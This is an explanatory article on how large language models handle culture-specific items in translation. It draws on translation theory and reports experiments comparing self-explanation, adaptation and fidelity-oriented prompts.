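# Cultural adaptation and faithfulness in translation by large language models

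## What it means to translate faithfully and to adapt to a culture

Translation puts a text written in one language into another. Cultural adaptation goes further: the translator changes references, manners or content so that the text suits readers in a target culture. Translators have argued for centuries over how much of this they may do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do it for anyone who types an instruction, and a Hindi sentence of six words is enough to show what is at stake: *Holi par Priya ne gujiya banai.*

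A direct translation from Hindi reads "Priya made gujiya for Holi." It keeps every word of the original, but a reader in Leeds who knows nothing of India learns only that somebody made something for some occasion. A Hindi speaker recognises Priya as an ordinary woman's name, gujiya as a sweet fried pastry, and Holi as the Hindu spring festival at which people throw coloured powder.

With an explanation, the sentence becomes "Priya made gujiya, the sweet fried pastries, for Holi, the Hindu spring festival." The reader in Leeds can now follow it, but the line loses its natural voice and would sound like a guidebook in a novel, because nobody who keeps Holi would talk like this to a neighbour.

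With local substitutes, the sentence becomes "Emily made hot cross buns for Easter," which reads as if it had been written in English. It still has a woman, a homemade treat and a religious holiday in spring, but it loses India and Hinduism and describes something that did not happen. That may be harmless in a picture book, but it would make a witness statement false.

Faithfulness is how far a translation keeps what the source says, implies and commits its author to, without adding anything. The Easter version fails mainly on commitment, because the Hindi author said that Priya celebrates Holi and made no claim about anyone called Emily. Cultural fit is how well English readers receive the version, and a translation can score high on one measure and low on the other.

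A faithful translation does not have to be literal. The Chinese dish name 蚂蚁上树 literally means "ants climbing a tree", because the minced pork looks like ants and the noodles like branches. *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the proper English as "Sauteed Vermicelli with Minced Pork", which describes the dish but loses the joke. Eugene Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, gives a similar example from the Bible. Translated literally into some languages, "gird up the loins of your mind" becomes an instruction to put a belt around the hips of your thoughts.

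Dish names like this one are culture-specific items, which are words or references tied to one culture, such as a dish, festival, institution or form of address, that have no ready equivalent in another. The Spanish scholar Javier Franco Aixelá, who popularized the term in the 1990s, argued that an item becomes culture-specific only when a particular text meets a particular target culture. Sausages, for example, are unremarkable in the United States and Britain but foreign in India, as Singh, Patidar and Vig (2024) point out in *Translating Across Cultures*. They had three Indian annotators go through dialogues from the American sitcom *Friends* and grade each item by how foreign it would seem to an Indian audience. Pizza and coffee fell in the lowest grade, for items foreign in origin but familiar in India, which the researchers left out of their analysis. Sushi and tacos were in the middle,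 and kimonos, rodeos and Thanksgiving were at the top.

Most researchers sort such items by a scheme from the British translation theorist Peter Newmark. It has five categories, and the *Friends* scripts supply examples of each:

- ecology (the Grand Canyon)
- material culture, which takes in food, clothes, houses and transport (a meatball sub)
- social culture, meaning work and leisure (bridesmaids, Halloween)
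- institutions, organisations and ideas (FICA, the American payroll tax)
- gestures and habits ("jazz hands")

Singh and colleagues added slang and figures of speech, offensive content, taboo topics, and humour to this list. The offensive and taboo items raise a different kind of problem from the rest. An Indian viewer may need help with FICA but understands "naked", so the only question is whether the adapted script should include the word.

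### References, manners and content

An adaptation can change what a text refers to, how people in it behave towards one another, or what it claims. Researchers often use one word for all three kinds of change, though some lose much more of the original than others.

Changes of reference are usually the mildest. Nida would let "white as snow" become "white as egret feathers" for people who have never seen snow and who use egret feathers to describe anything very white. The phrase still means "extremely white", which is all it needed to mean. Replacing gujiya with hot cross buns is a similar substitution, but it loses more, because readers could also learn from the original pastry where Priya lives and what she celebrates.

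Manners include greetings, forms of address, politeness and directness, and adapting them can also change a text's content. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells believers to "greet one another with a holy kiss". J. B. Phillips, in a modern English version that Nida admired, has them "give one another a hearty handshake all around", which keeps the warmth of the greeting but loses its holiness. Similarly, an office email might read "The report is late. Send it today." An adapter writing for colleagues who expect softer requests might change this to "I wonder whether the report could be ready today." The tone now suits them, but the email no longer says that the report is late.

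Content is what a writer asserts, whom the writer blames, and what the writer is willing to mention. French translators of the seventeenth century removed vulgar and sexual passages from Greek and Latin authors and updated old references. Their readers called the results *belles infidèles*, beautiful and unfaithful, a sexist phrase that Singh and colleagues recall in introducing their own work. Translators may also be tempted to change content for reasons other than prudery. Nida reports that in many parts of West Africa, people sweep a chief's path clean, and throwing a branch onto it is a grievous insult. Readers there are shocked when the disciples strew branches before Jesus on his way into Jerusalem. A translator could have the disciples sweep the road instead, which would fit the culture but misreport the story. Nida would keep the branches and explain them in a footnote, reasoning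 that people everywhere know that other peoples behave differently.

An instruction such as "make this suitable for readers in Ghana" leaves unclear which of these changes a translator or model may make. Much of the disagreement over whether adaptation improves or distorts a translation arises because people have different kinds of change in mind.

### The theories that the experiments borrow

People who test language models on cultural translation have borrowed most of their vocabulary from four theorists, but they have not always adopted the theory behind it.

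Nida, a linguist who worked on Bible translation, distinguished formal from dynamic equivalence. A formal translation matches the source piece by piece, nouns for nouns and idioms for idioms, and uses notes for explanation. A dynamic translation focuses on the reader's response, aiming for readers to relate to the message in substantially the same way as the first audience did. It succeeds if someone who knows both languages and cultures well could say, "That is just the way we would say it."

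Nida required a dynamically equivalent translation to reflect the meaning and intent of the source and to carry over the author's irony and sarcasm, though later writers often cite dynamic equivalence as a licence for freedom. He thought it impossible to remove the Pharisees or the Lamb of God from the New Testament because its message depends on them. He considered it an error to change "demon possessed" to "mentally distressed", since this misrepresents how people of the time saw the world. He also admitted that the idea has a central weakness, because translators cannot always be sure how the original audience responded or was meant to respond.

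Newmark distinguishes semantic translation, which stays near the author's meaning, from communicative translation, which is meant to produce the intended effect on the reader. These definitions are close to working instructions, and Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, turned them into prompts with little change. Their semantic prompt stresses preserving the source's information and discourages paraphrase and additions the source doesn't state. Their communicative prompt asks for wording that is natural and culturally appropriate for the target readers and serves the same purpose as the original.

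They also based a scoring scheme on the theorists' ideas, with short Chinese examples of better and worse translations. In one, a woman is playing the pipa, a Chinese lute, and "pipa" is rated better than "banjo". In another, a speaker uses a proverb in which Cao Cao, a second-century warlord, turns up as soon as anyone mentions him. Here "speak of the devil" is rated better than a version that keeps Cao Cao. Both verdicts are defensible, because the pipa is an object in the scene and a banjo would be a different one, whereas nobody who uses the proverb is talking about the warlord. But choosing whether to keep or replace the Chinese item requires judging what it does in its sentence, and neither "stay close" nor "adapt" expresses that rule.

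The terms domestication and foreignisation come from the American translator and scholar Lawrence Venuti (2012), in *The Translation Studies Reader*. Domestication brings a text towards the reader's culture, while foreignisation keeps the source culture visible. Venuti considers the choice political, since a smooth English version hides the fact that it was translated and puts a foreign work to domestic uses. There are ethical arguments on both sides. Others who borrow the terms often leave out two of his qualifications. He holds that all translation domesticates to some degree, and that foreignising goes beyond literalness by drawing on unusual dialects, registers and styles within the reader's own language. An experimenter who asks a model for a word-for-word version is therefore not asking for foreignisation in his sense. Yuan and colleagues credit Venuti with the scoring dimension they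 call cultural adaptation, which favours "speak of the devil". This is odd, because he is best known for distrusting such smooth translations.

The German theorist Hans Vermeer argued that the purpose of a translation, which he called its *skopos* (Greek for "aim"), decides the method, so the same passage can be correctly translated in different ways. In the essay that Venuti reprints, Vermeer gives the example of a will with smudged ink. Depending on whether a mark is an apostrophe or a blot, one clause leaves two nephews either *deux cent mille francs*, two hundred thousand each, or *d'eux cent mille francs*, one hundred thousand for each of them. If a German court has to settle the inheritance, the translator must show the judge both readings, with a note. If the will is a passing incident in a novel, a note would interrupt the story, and the translator does better to invent a similar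 ambiguity in German, perhaps over a doubtful comma in a sum of money.

Vermeer wrote that a translator *may* adapt a text to the target culture but has no duty to, and that the most faithful possible imitation of the original is itself a legitimate purpose. He complained about being read as putting function ahead of faithfulness, though researchers, including Singh and colleagues, sometimes summarise him that way. He also thought that when the gap between the source text and the target culture is too wide, the result is a rewritten text and no longer a translation. Emily's hot cross buns are at least close to that limit.

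In *Function plus Loyalty*, Christiane Nord (2007), who belongs to Vermeer's school, adds loyalty to the principle that purpose decides method, so that translators are not free to do anything a client will pay for. She distinguishes fidelity, a likeness between two texts, from loyalty, a duty the translator owes to the author, the client and the readers, none of whom expects to be betrayed. Translators may still adapt, but she thinks loyalty may oblige them to disclose their purpose and defend their choices. In their 1999 German New Testament, Nord and the theologian Klaus Berger put an added word in square brackets and explained their method in a long preface. Reviewers still attacked some of the modernised wording, and Nord replied that once translators have declared a purpose, critics can only ask whether they achieved it. That seems too quick, because critics may also object to the purpose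 itself. Her argument for disclosure is more convincing, and it applies directly to text that reaches readers without a translator's name.

### Seven ways to handle a culture-specific item

In practice, a translator has a limited number of ways to handle a word like "porridge". Researchers who study language models most often use the list by the linguist Eirlys Davies, who compared translations of the Harry Potter books in 2003.

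| Strategy | What the translator does | Example from Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Keeps the item without comment | The French version leaves "pub" and "porridge" in English |
| Addition | Keeps the item and explains it | In French, Harry asks what a prefect is and Ron tells him |
| Omission | Drops the item | Yorkshire pudding and gravy vanish from the French Christmas dinner |
| Globalisation | Uses a more general, culture-neutral term | "Rock cakes" become biscuits in French |
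| Localisation | Uses an item from the target culture | Christmas cake becomes *bûche de Noël* |
| Transformation | Alters the item so far that some would call it distortion | A vomit-flavoured sweet tastes of rubbish in French |
| Creation | Puts in a cultural item that the source does not have | The cat Mrs Norris becomes "Mrs Purr" in Italian |

The three English versions of the Hindi sentence are examples of preservation, addition and localisation. "Priya made sweets for the spring festival" would be globalisation. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that human translators most often take this approach with Chinese dishes, replacing the name with a plain description of what it means.

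Davies argued that the choice of strategy does not determine how foreign or familiar the finished book will feel, and did not present the seven strategies as a scale from faithful to free. A translation that preserves all the references to pubs but localises all those to puddings has no single position on such a scale. Davies therefore thought it often better to consider the items in a book as a set than one at a time.

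Singh and colleagues used the list to classify the changes models made to the *Friends* scripts. Because the scripts were adapted for India but stayed in English, preservation meant leaving an item unchanged, and creation meant adding an Indian reference where the script had no cultural reference. An editor would probably question a human adapter who did the latter often.

### A prompt as a translator's brief

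None of this mattered much to people who built translation software, because users had no way to specify who would read the translation or what those readers wanted it for. Users chose two languages and pasted in a text, and some services also let them choose formal or informal address. Engineers trained these systems on existing translations, so the output followed whatever habits the human translators shared.

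Language models can follow instructions written in ordinary words. In 2024, Singh and colleagues still judged specialised translation systems more correct, but saw this ability and cultural knowledge as the language models' advantages. Language models have since overtaken specialised systems in quality, at least for literary text. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate translations of sentences from novels on a scale of one to seven. Grok-4.1 averaged 5.18 and GPT-4 5.14, compared with 3.10 for NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from Meta, and 4.76 for Seed-X, a newer dedicated model.

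The instruction a user types closely resembles what Vermeer called the commission and translators usually call the brief, a statement of the goal and the conditions for reaching it. He observed that clients seldom give one. They write something like "Please translate the accompanying text" and leave the translator to infer the rest from the situation, such as that an article on astronomy is meant for astronomers. A model given a pasted paragraph has much less context from which to infer this. Vermeer also expected translators to argue with clients who misunderstand the target culture and to refuse commissions that make no sense. A model can ask questions too, but in most of the experiments it gets one instruction and returns one text.

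The right brief for a translation depends on the job. For creative work, Singh and colleagues want an adaptation to be local, natural and inoffensive while keeping the meaning of the dialogue, and they accept that serving the audience may mean being unfaithful to the original. They put factual accuracy first for legal or medical texts. A prompt that names only a country does not specify which of these jobs the model should do.

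Experimenters mostly compare three kinds of instruction. A direct prompt is only an instruction to translate into a named language, such as "Translate this into English." An adaptation prompt is an instruction to make the translation suit a named culture or audience, such as "Translate this for schoolchildren in Ireland, and change whatever they would find strange." With a self-explanation prompt, the model first explains the culture-specific items, here gujiya and Holi, and then translates using its own explanation. The explanation gives the model more to work with, but the prompt doesn't specify the reader, so the choice between keeping gujiya and replacing it with hot cross buns is as open as it was under the direct prompt.

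## Prompts that explain cultural terms before translating

A self-explanation prompt can help only if a model has learned more about gujiya than its translations show. A model may have learned what the word means but still copy it into English without explanation when simply asked to translate. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, proposed self-explanation as a way to draw out such knowledge, and compared it with prompts that supplied the same kind of information from outside the model.

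### An experiment with sentences from Wikipedia

Sentences that are rich in culture-specific items and already have a good human translation are hard to find. Yao and colleagues gathered theirs largely by software, from Wikipedia articles and existing collections of translated text. The software linked names in the English sentences to Wikipedia articles and kept those whose topic fitted one of Newmark's categories. This excluded gestures and habits, which have no corresponding Wikipedia topics. The researchers also required each item to have a country of origin in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They collected 6,948 sentence pairs between English and Chinese, French, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, with 6,983 different items from 235 countries and regions.

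Many of these items would be easy to translate. The researchers' examples include a Dutch football club, a Japanese expressway and the film *A Few Good Men*, as well as cannoli and burritos. A Chinese reader may not know the club, but its name needs little adaptation.

In the 2024 revision of the study, the researchers compared four prompts on the 778 English-to-Chinese sentences. They used GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind the early ChatGPT, and LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta. Both date from 2023 and are long obsolete. For a sentence about bakeries that sell cannoli, the prompts worked like this:

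- The basic prompt was a direct prompt.
- The supplied-translation prompt first gave Chinese renderings of "cannoli" from Wikidata, such as one meaning "ricotta cheese rolls".
- The supplied-explanation prompt first gave a description from Wikipedia, saying that cannoli are Italian pastries made of fried tubes of dough.
- The self-explanation prompt had the model describe cannoli itself before translating.

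Each prompt also contained two worked examples. Even in the self-explanation condition, the researchers told the model which term to explain. Someone translating a page of a novel would have to pick out the terms first or rely on the model to do it.

### Matching a dictionary and being understood

Yao and colleagues devised two measures. The first, CSI-Match ("CSI" stands for culture-specific item), compares the model's sentence with a list of accepted translations of the item and scores the closest resemblance from 0 to 100:

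CSI-Match = the highest value of (1 − d(t, s)) × 100

Here *t* is any accepted translation and *s* is any stretch of the model's sentence. The distance *d* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

One of the test sentences describes Shanghai's fried pork chop as a variation on Wiener schnitzel, which is made with veal. The accepted Chinese name for the Austrian dish has six characters, 维也纳炸牛排, "Viennese fried steak". Google Translate and ChatGPT both wrote 维也纳炸猪排, "Viennese fried pork chop". One character in six differs, so *d* is 1/6 and the score is about 83. Meta's NLLB spelled out "Wiener schnitzel" by sound, as 维也纳施尼切尔. Only the three characters for "Vienna" match, which gives a score of 50. The researchers wanted a measure that would allow reasonable variations in wording,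 but this one gives the version with the wrong meat a higher score than the one that names the right dish, although the meat is what the Shanghai cooks changed.

Their other measure is a win rate called pragmatic translation assessment, or PTA. A rater sees the English sentence with the model's translation and a human reference translation in random order, then chooses the one with the "more understandable" Chinese for the item, ignoring the rest of the sentence. If both render the item identically, the result is a tie. PTA is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins. Ties don't count as wins, so a score below 50 does not necessarily mean that the human translation won more often. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and a native Chinese speaker also rated a sample of 200 translations.

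### What the explanations changed

The English-to-Chinese results were as follows. The last column covers only items that had no established Chinese translation.

| Model and prompt | CSI-Match | Win rate, all items | Win rate, no established translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic | 66.2 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| GPT-3.5, supplied translation | 84.0 | 35.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5, supplied explanation | 67.1 | 35.8 | 41.3 |
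| GPT-3.5, self-explanation | 67.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA2, basic | 43.7 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA2, supplied translation | 82.2 | 16.6 | – |
| LLaMA2, supplied explanation | 43.3 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| LLaMA2, self-explanation | 47.8 | 10.3 | 12.7 |

Supplying a translation raised CSI-Match far more than anything else did, partly because a model could score well by copying. The researchers put the Wikidata rendering into the prompt and then checked whether the output resembled it. Copying is sometimes right, as when a film has an official Chinese title. But LLaMA2's CSI-Match nearly doubled while its win rate rose by only about five points, which suggests that much of the improvement was of little use to readers.

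Explanations should help most when no dictionary entry exists, and for GPT-3.5 they seemed to. Its win rate in these cases was 31.7% with the basic prompt, 36.5% when the model wrote its own explanation, and 41.3% when the researchers supplied one. However, these percentages correspond to 20, 23 and 26 wins among roughly 63 items. A gain of three or even six wins could easily be luck, particularly because the researchers ran GPT-3.5 at a setting that makes its output vary between runs. The overall gain from self-explanation, about 27 more wins in 778 sentences, is better evidence that the method had an effect, though a small one.

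LLaMA2 gained less. On items without an established translation, it had three more wins when given explanations and one more when it wrote its own. Across all items, its win rate fell slightly with either kind of explanation. Yao and colleagues suspect that such a small model knew too little about the items and was too weak at translating into Chinese. Their comparison of prompts did not cover Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, where GPT-3.5 with a basic prompt matched accepted translations less well than Google Translate did.

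Self-explanation worked well on "milk toast", an American breakfast dish of toasted bread in warm milk. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 translated it into Chinese as just "toast". After first explaining the dish, it wrote "toasted bread soaked in milk", which is clearer and closer to the English meaning. It did worse when given a correct explanation from Wikipedia, producing a word-for-word "milk toast" that tied with the human translation.

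### A clear translation can still be wrong

The English sentence "Just like polenta concia in Italy, it is eaten as a main dish" is a harder case. Under the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 left "polenta concia" in Latin letters. When the researchers supplied the Wikidata translation, the model copied it, but that translation only imitates the sound of "polenta" and would tell a Chinese reader little about the dish. With either kind of explanation, the model wrote 奶酪玉米粥 ("cheese corn porridge"), which both GPT-4o and the human rater preferred to the reference translation.

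This makes sense because Chinese readers know corn porridge, and polenta concia does contain cheese. But the translation omits the dish's name, so a reader could not look it up or recognise it on a menu in Turin. The human translator also left out the name, writing "corn porridge", so the comparison did not test whether readers would rather keep it. A translator could have kept the name and added a short description.

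The win also doesn't show whether the cheese belongs there, because raters were asked which version is easier to understand, not whether it is correct. A rater who knew Italian food might still penalise an invented ingredient, but the instructions give no reason to do so.

One English sentence compares Ireland's breakfast roll to a breakfast burrito. After first explaining the term, LLaMA2 produced a garbled translation in which the burrito became a "breakfast shell". GPT-4o and the human rater both still preferred it to the human translation, because the human translator had replaced the burrito with the word "this", which conveys even less.

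When Yao and colleagues sorted translations by strategy, descriptions of the item beat every other strategy more than half the time, and substitutes from the target culture beat everything except descriptions. On a test like this, "hot cross buns" would probably beat "gujiya" in a translation for readers in Leeds. The win rate therefore measures one part of cultural fit, and a prompt may raise it by making the translation less faithful.

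A later benchmark tries to stop clear mistranslations from winning. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, collected 7,959 Chinese expressions in context, including idioms, slang and culture-specific items, with English translations. For each expression, annotators wrote a one-sentence explanation of what it means. A model judge compares a new translation with that explanation and scores it like this:

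score = validity × (α × fidelity + β × clarity)

Validity is 1 if the translation refers to the right thing and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is how well the translation keeps the meaning and force of the original, clarity is how easily an English reader can follow it, and the weights α and β depend on the type of expression. Because validity multiplies everything else, a translation that refers to the wrong thing scores zero however readable it is. A breakfast shell or a pork schnitzel should score zero for this reason. "Cheese corn porridge" would probably pass, because a bland but accurate rendering is valid under the judge's instructions, but it would then lose marks for fidelity.

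Han and colleagues gave the models they tested no explanations, so they did not test self-explanation. They report that models often misread, generalised or omitted cultural expressions, but their preprint leaves the tables of model scores blank. What they add here is mainly a list of seven errors:

- omission, where the expression disappears
- literalisation, where the translation keeps the words but loses the idiom
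- sense error, where the translation picks the wrong meaning
- neutralisation, where a generic phrase replaces something distinctive
- mis-substitution, where a local equivalent misleads
- pragmatic shift, where politeness or social relations change
- over-interpretation, where the translation adds explanations or judgements that the source lacks

An accurate explanation should help a model avoid literalisation and sense errors. But it could also encourage neutralisation, as with polenta, or over-interpretation if the model pastes the explanation into the sentence. Even the benchmark doesn't clearly distinguish helping a reader from over-interpreting. A short gloss such as "Kang, a heated brick bed" scores well under its instructions for judging clarity, but could count as an unwarranted addition under its list of errors.

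### When an explanation misleads the model

A model asked to explain a term before translating it may explain it wrongly and carry the mistake into the translation. If it believed gujiya was a kind of necklace, its translation would say that Priya was making jewellery for Holi. The basic prompt might have left "gujiya" untranslated, which is unhelpful but not false. Running the prompt again may not catch the mistake. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 retry sentences in which it had badly misjudged a culture-specific item, both new attempts were also bad in about half the cases. The figure for Grok-4.1 was 42%.

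Yao and colleagues did not grade their models' explanations, so it is unknown how many of LLaMA2's losses began with a false one. Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese menus comes closer to testing the effect of false explanations, because some of the recipes they supplied were for the wrong dish. In 2024 they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on dish names from Chinese restaurants in Britain. For each name, software searched about 1.4 million Chinese recipes for the closest match, which the researchers put into the prompt. In one version of the prompt, the model had to explain the cultural terms using the recipe before translating. In another, it had to neutralise, which meant describing the dish by its ingredients, cooking method and main characteristics.

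Ten native Chinese speakers fluent in English rated translations of 45 dishes from 0 to 10 for cross-cultural adaptation. The researchers had sorted the names into concrete ones, such as sweet and sour pork, creative ones, such as "water-boiled fish" (which actually comes in hot chilli oil), and abstract ones, such as "Buddha jumps over the wall" (an abalone dish). These are the changes in average rating compared with a basic prompt:

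| Model and prompt | Concrete names | Creative names | Abstract names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, recipe | −0.93 | +0.67 | +1.74 |
| GPT-3.5, recipe and explanation | −0.03 | +0.60 | +1.35 |
| GPT-3.5, recipe and neutralisation | +0.37 | +1.21 | +1.03 |
| GPT-4o, recipe | −0.04 | +0.80 | +2.28 |
| GPT-4o, recipe and explanation | +0.43 | +0.98 | +1.68 |
| GPT-4o, recipe and neutralisation | +1.32 | +2.83 | +3.20 |

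Adding recipes to the prompt made GPT-3.5 worse at translating the simplest dish names. Zhang and colleagues found that the models sometimes picked up irrelevant details from the recipes. The term for "sweet and sour", for instance, goes with pork, chicken or fish, so the search could return a recipe with the wrong main ingredient. Names like "ants climbing a tree" belong to a single dish, so the right recipe was easier to find.

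Asking for an explanation first undid nearly all the harm to GPT-3.5's translations of concrete names, perhaps because the extra step helped the model work out which parts of the recipe mattered. With abstract names, though, both models did better with the recipe alone. These differences are tentative because there were only 15 dishes of each kind, but they give little reason to think that explaining helps much once a model has good information.

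The instruction to neutralise helped GPT-4o much more. Its basic translation of 三不沾, a sweet egg dish whose name means that it does not stick to three things, was "Not sticky in three ways". Given a recipe and the instruction to neutralise, it wrote "Osmanthus Egg Custard". Unlike a request for an explanation, this instruction also specifies how to render the name. Han and colleagues list neutralisation as an error, and in a novel it often would be, but someone choosing dinner mostly wants to know what is in the dish. Ratings from English-speaking diners would be useful, since the people who rated these dishes could read the Chinese names.

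### Recognising the right translation and failing to use it

Yuan and colleagues tested whether models apply their cultural knowledge when translating. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about the culture-specific items in their sentences from novels. Each question offered four translations, only one of which fitted the context. They then compared how well each model translated sentences whose questions it had answered correctly with how well it translated the rest.

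All seven models translated items better when they recognised them, by 0.53 to 0.78 points on the researchers' seven-point scale for whether an item keeps its intended meaning. Part of this gap may exist because some items, such as famous festivals, are easier both to recognise and to translate. But models sometimes translated an item badly even after choosing its correct meaning in a multiple-choice question. In one Chinese sentence, a man says that women are all 一个心眼, meaning that they are stubborn once they have made up their minds. Asked to translate the key term, a model picked "stubbornness" over "eyes in one's heart", "inner wisdom" and "mind's eye", but it wrote "Women are all heart-eyed" in its own translation of the sentence.

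Yuan and colleagues call this a knowledge-application gap. Their test probably exaggerates the gap, because picking "stubbornness" from a list is easier than thinking of it, especially when the alternatives are as strange as "eyes in one's heart". But the example of the heart-eyed women suggests that the model had some relevant knowledge and didn't use it, which is the problem self-explanation is meant to fix.

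Their remedy is close to self-explanation. The model first lists the culture-specific items in a sentence, explains them and recommends translations. It then translates the sentence with these notes in front of it. Unlike in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model has to find the terms itself. Yuan and colleagues label the results ambiguously, but they appear to divide the sentences as before, by whether the model had answered the questions correctly. On that reading, the scores for how well the translation adapts each item to its readers changed as follows:

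| Model | Recognised items, one step | Recognised items, two steps | Other items, one step | Other items, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.44 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.64 | 4.77 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.97 | 5.23 | 4.47 | 4.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.17 | 5.37 | 4.59 | 4.75 |

The improvement is not consistent in these figures, although Yuan and colleagues describe it that way. The two larger Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved on both kinds of item, while Llama-3-8B got worse on both. Qwen2.5-7B improved on items it had recognised and got worse on the others, possibly because mistakes in its notes carried over into its translations. That is a guess without a check of the notes, and the model's scores for keeping the intended meaning rose slightly on both kinds of item. Still, together with LLaMA2's results, these figures suggest that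 small models are poor candidates for self-explanation.

None of these three groups tried self-explanation on a model as strong as the leading ones of late 2026. Such models usually reason in writing before they answer, so they may already explain unfamiliar terms without a special prompt. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested four Qwen3 models and the translation model Seed-X with and without a reasoning step. Reasoning raised overall scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, with the largest gain in fidelity to the source's meaning and the smallest in naturalness.

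## Prompts that ask for closeness to the source or ease for the reader

Even a model that can explain gujiya and Holi has to either keep the words in its English translation or replace them. Newmark's aim of semantic translation would keep them, while his aim of communicative translation could replace them if they would puzzle the reader. In 2026 Yuan and colleagues compared prompts based on these two aims with a direct prompt. They tested eleven language models, one of them both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of twelve sets of results.

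### Sentences from novels, scored in five ways

CanMT is a set of test sentences from well-known novels and their published translations. The novels include *The Great Gatsby*, *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina*, Yasunari Kawabata's *The Old Capital* and Yu Hua's *To Live*. Software paired each sentence with its published translation, two language models picked out the culture-specific items, and a third filtered their list. Its creators then limited how often any one item could appear, and human reviewers removed or repaired pairs that didn't match. This left 1,470 sentences with 2,725 culture-specific items, in twelve translation directions among English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Russian, eight of them into or out of Chinese.

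The models in CanMT translated one sentence at a time, so every sentence had to make sense on its own. A literary translator working on a whole novel, by contrast, can explain a pipa when it first appears and use the word freely afterwards.

GPT-5-nano scored each translation from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, with the original and the published translation in front of it:

- contextual accuracy: whether the culture-specific item means what the author meant by it
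- cultural adaptation: whether the item suits readers of the target language while keeping its core cultural content
- functional equivalence: whether the sentence does the same job, such as informing, criticising or persuading
- fidelity: how much of the sentence's literal meaning, content and structure survives
- naturalness: whether the sentence reads as if a native speaker had written it

The first two scores concern only the culture-specific items, and the other three concern the whole sentence.

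Fidelity in this scheme means something more literal than faithfulness usually does. One of the researchers' examples is a sarcastic Chinese question that literally means "Do I have to give you an award?" For functional equivalence, they prefer "What do you want, a medal?" because it sounds as rude as the original. Many translators would also call this version faithful, since it keeps what the speaker implies. But the instructions for scoring fidelity penalise paraphrase, so it should get a lower fidelity score. A prompt that permits rewording will therefore tend to lower fidelity scores even when the translation keeps the author's meaning.

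The cultural adaptation score is also narrower than its name suggests, because it does not measure how many foreign things a translator has replaced with local ones. A standard, accepted translation of an item can get full marks. A version that discards the item's cultural content should lose marks, so "Emily made hot cross buns for Easter" would probably score badly.

### More natural, less literal

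In the direct prompt, the researchers called the model a professional translation expert and asked only for a translation. The communicative prompt included the instruction "Adapt phrasing, idioms, and culturally specific items to ensure fluency" and required the model to preserve the meaning and omit nothing. The semantic prompt included "Stay close to the source wording and avoid unnecessary adaptation."

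With the communicative prompt, the naturalness of translations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose from 4.61 to 4.94, while fidelity fell from 5.10 to 4.94. Functional equivalence rose by 0.17, and contextual accuracy and cultural adaptation hardly changed. The semantic prompt had a smaller, opposite effect, raising fidelity and lowering naturalness by 0.09 each.

The other models mostly followed the same pattern under the communicative prompt. The table shows how many of the twelve sets of results rose or fell compared with the direct prompt, and the average change. Where the counts add up to eleven, one score stayed the same.

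| Dimension | Communicative: rose / fell | Average change | Semantic: rose / fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | 3 / 8 | −0.03 | 8 / 3 | +0.02 |
| Cultural adaptation | 7 / 5 | 0.00 | 5 / 7 | −0.01 |
| Functional equivalence | 9 / 2 | +0.06 | 3 / 9 | −0.05 |
| Fidelity | 2 / 10 | −0.10 | 5 / 7 | 0.00 |
| Naturalness | 11 / 1 | +0.14 | 1 / 11 | −0.13 |

These are small changes on a seven-point scale, and Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error for them. When they reran the direct prompt with GPT-4o at its least random setting, the model's average over the five dimensions rose from 4.96 to 5.11, which gives an idea of the noise. The communicative prompt raised that average by only 0.07.

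Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the pattern, though, because GPT-4o's naturalness and fidelity scores moved in opposite directions in most language pairings. Naturalness rose in all twelve language directions, by between 0.15 and 0.46, and fidelity fell in ten of them. The largest fall was half a point, from Spanish into English.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model whose naturalness fell under the communicative prompt. The fall came entirely from Chinese into Russian, where its naturalness dropped by a full point. Its average naturalness over the other eleven directions stayed the same, but its fidelity fell in those directions too.

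Yuan and colleagues conclude that the communicative prompt improved naturalness, functional equivalence and cultural adaptation in most models. This is fair for the first two, but the evidence for cultural adaptation is weak. The cultural adaptation score rose in only seven of twelve cases, by at most 0.09, and the falls cancelled out the rises. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the semantic prompt, which discouraged adaptation, produced a higher score than the communicative prompt.

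The researchers also write that communicative strategies "significantly enhance target readers' comprehension", but no human readers took part in this comparison. GPT-5-nano was used in their place, and how well its scores match human judgment is a separate problem. A more cautious reading is that the prompt made sentences smoother without making their cultural references easier to follow. Much of the smoothing may have been in ordinary phrasing, such as word order, which affects the naturalness score but not the two scores for culture-specific items.

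The comparison with the direct prompt is also flawed, because both of the other prompts began by calling the model an award-winning literary translator, which changed its role as well as its instructions. Comparing the two literary prompts with each other removes this problem, and the trade-off remains. The communicative prompt gave higher naturalness in all twelve sets of results and lower fidelity in nine.

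The semantic prompt reduced naturalness in almost every case and did not raise average fidelity. One likely reason is that the models already stayed close to the source without being asked.

### What models do unasked

Yuan and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each model's default translations and those it produced under the other two prompts. Cosine similarity compares two texts after software has turned each into a list of numbers. Most models' default translations were closer to the semantic ones, and this held when the researchers changed how random the output was.

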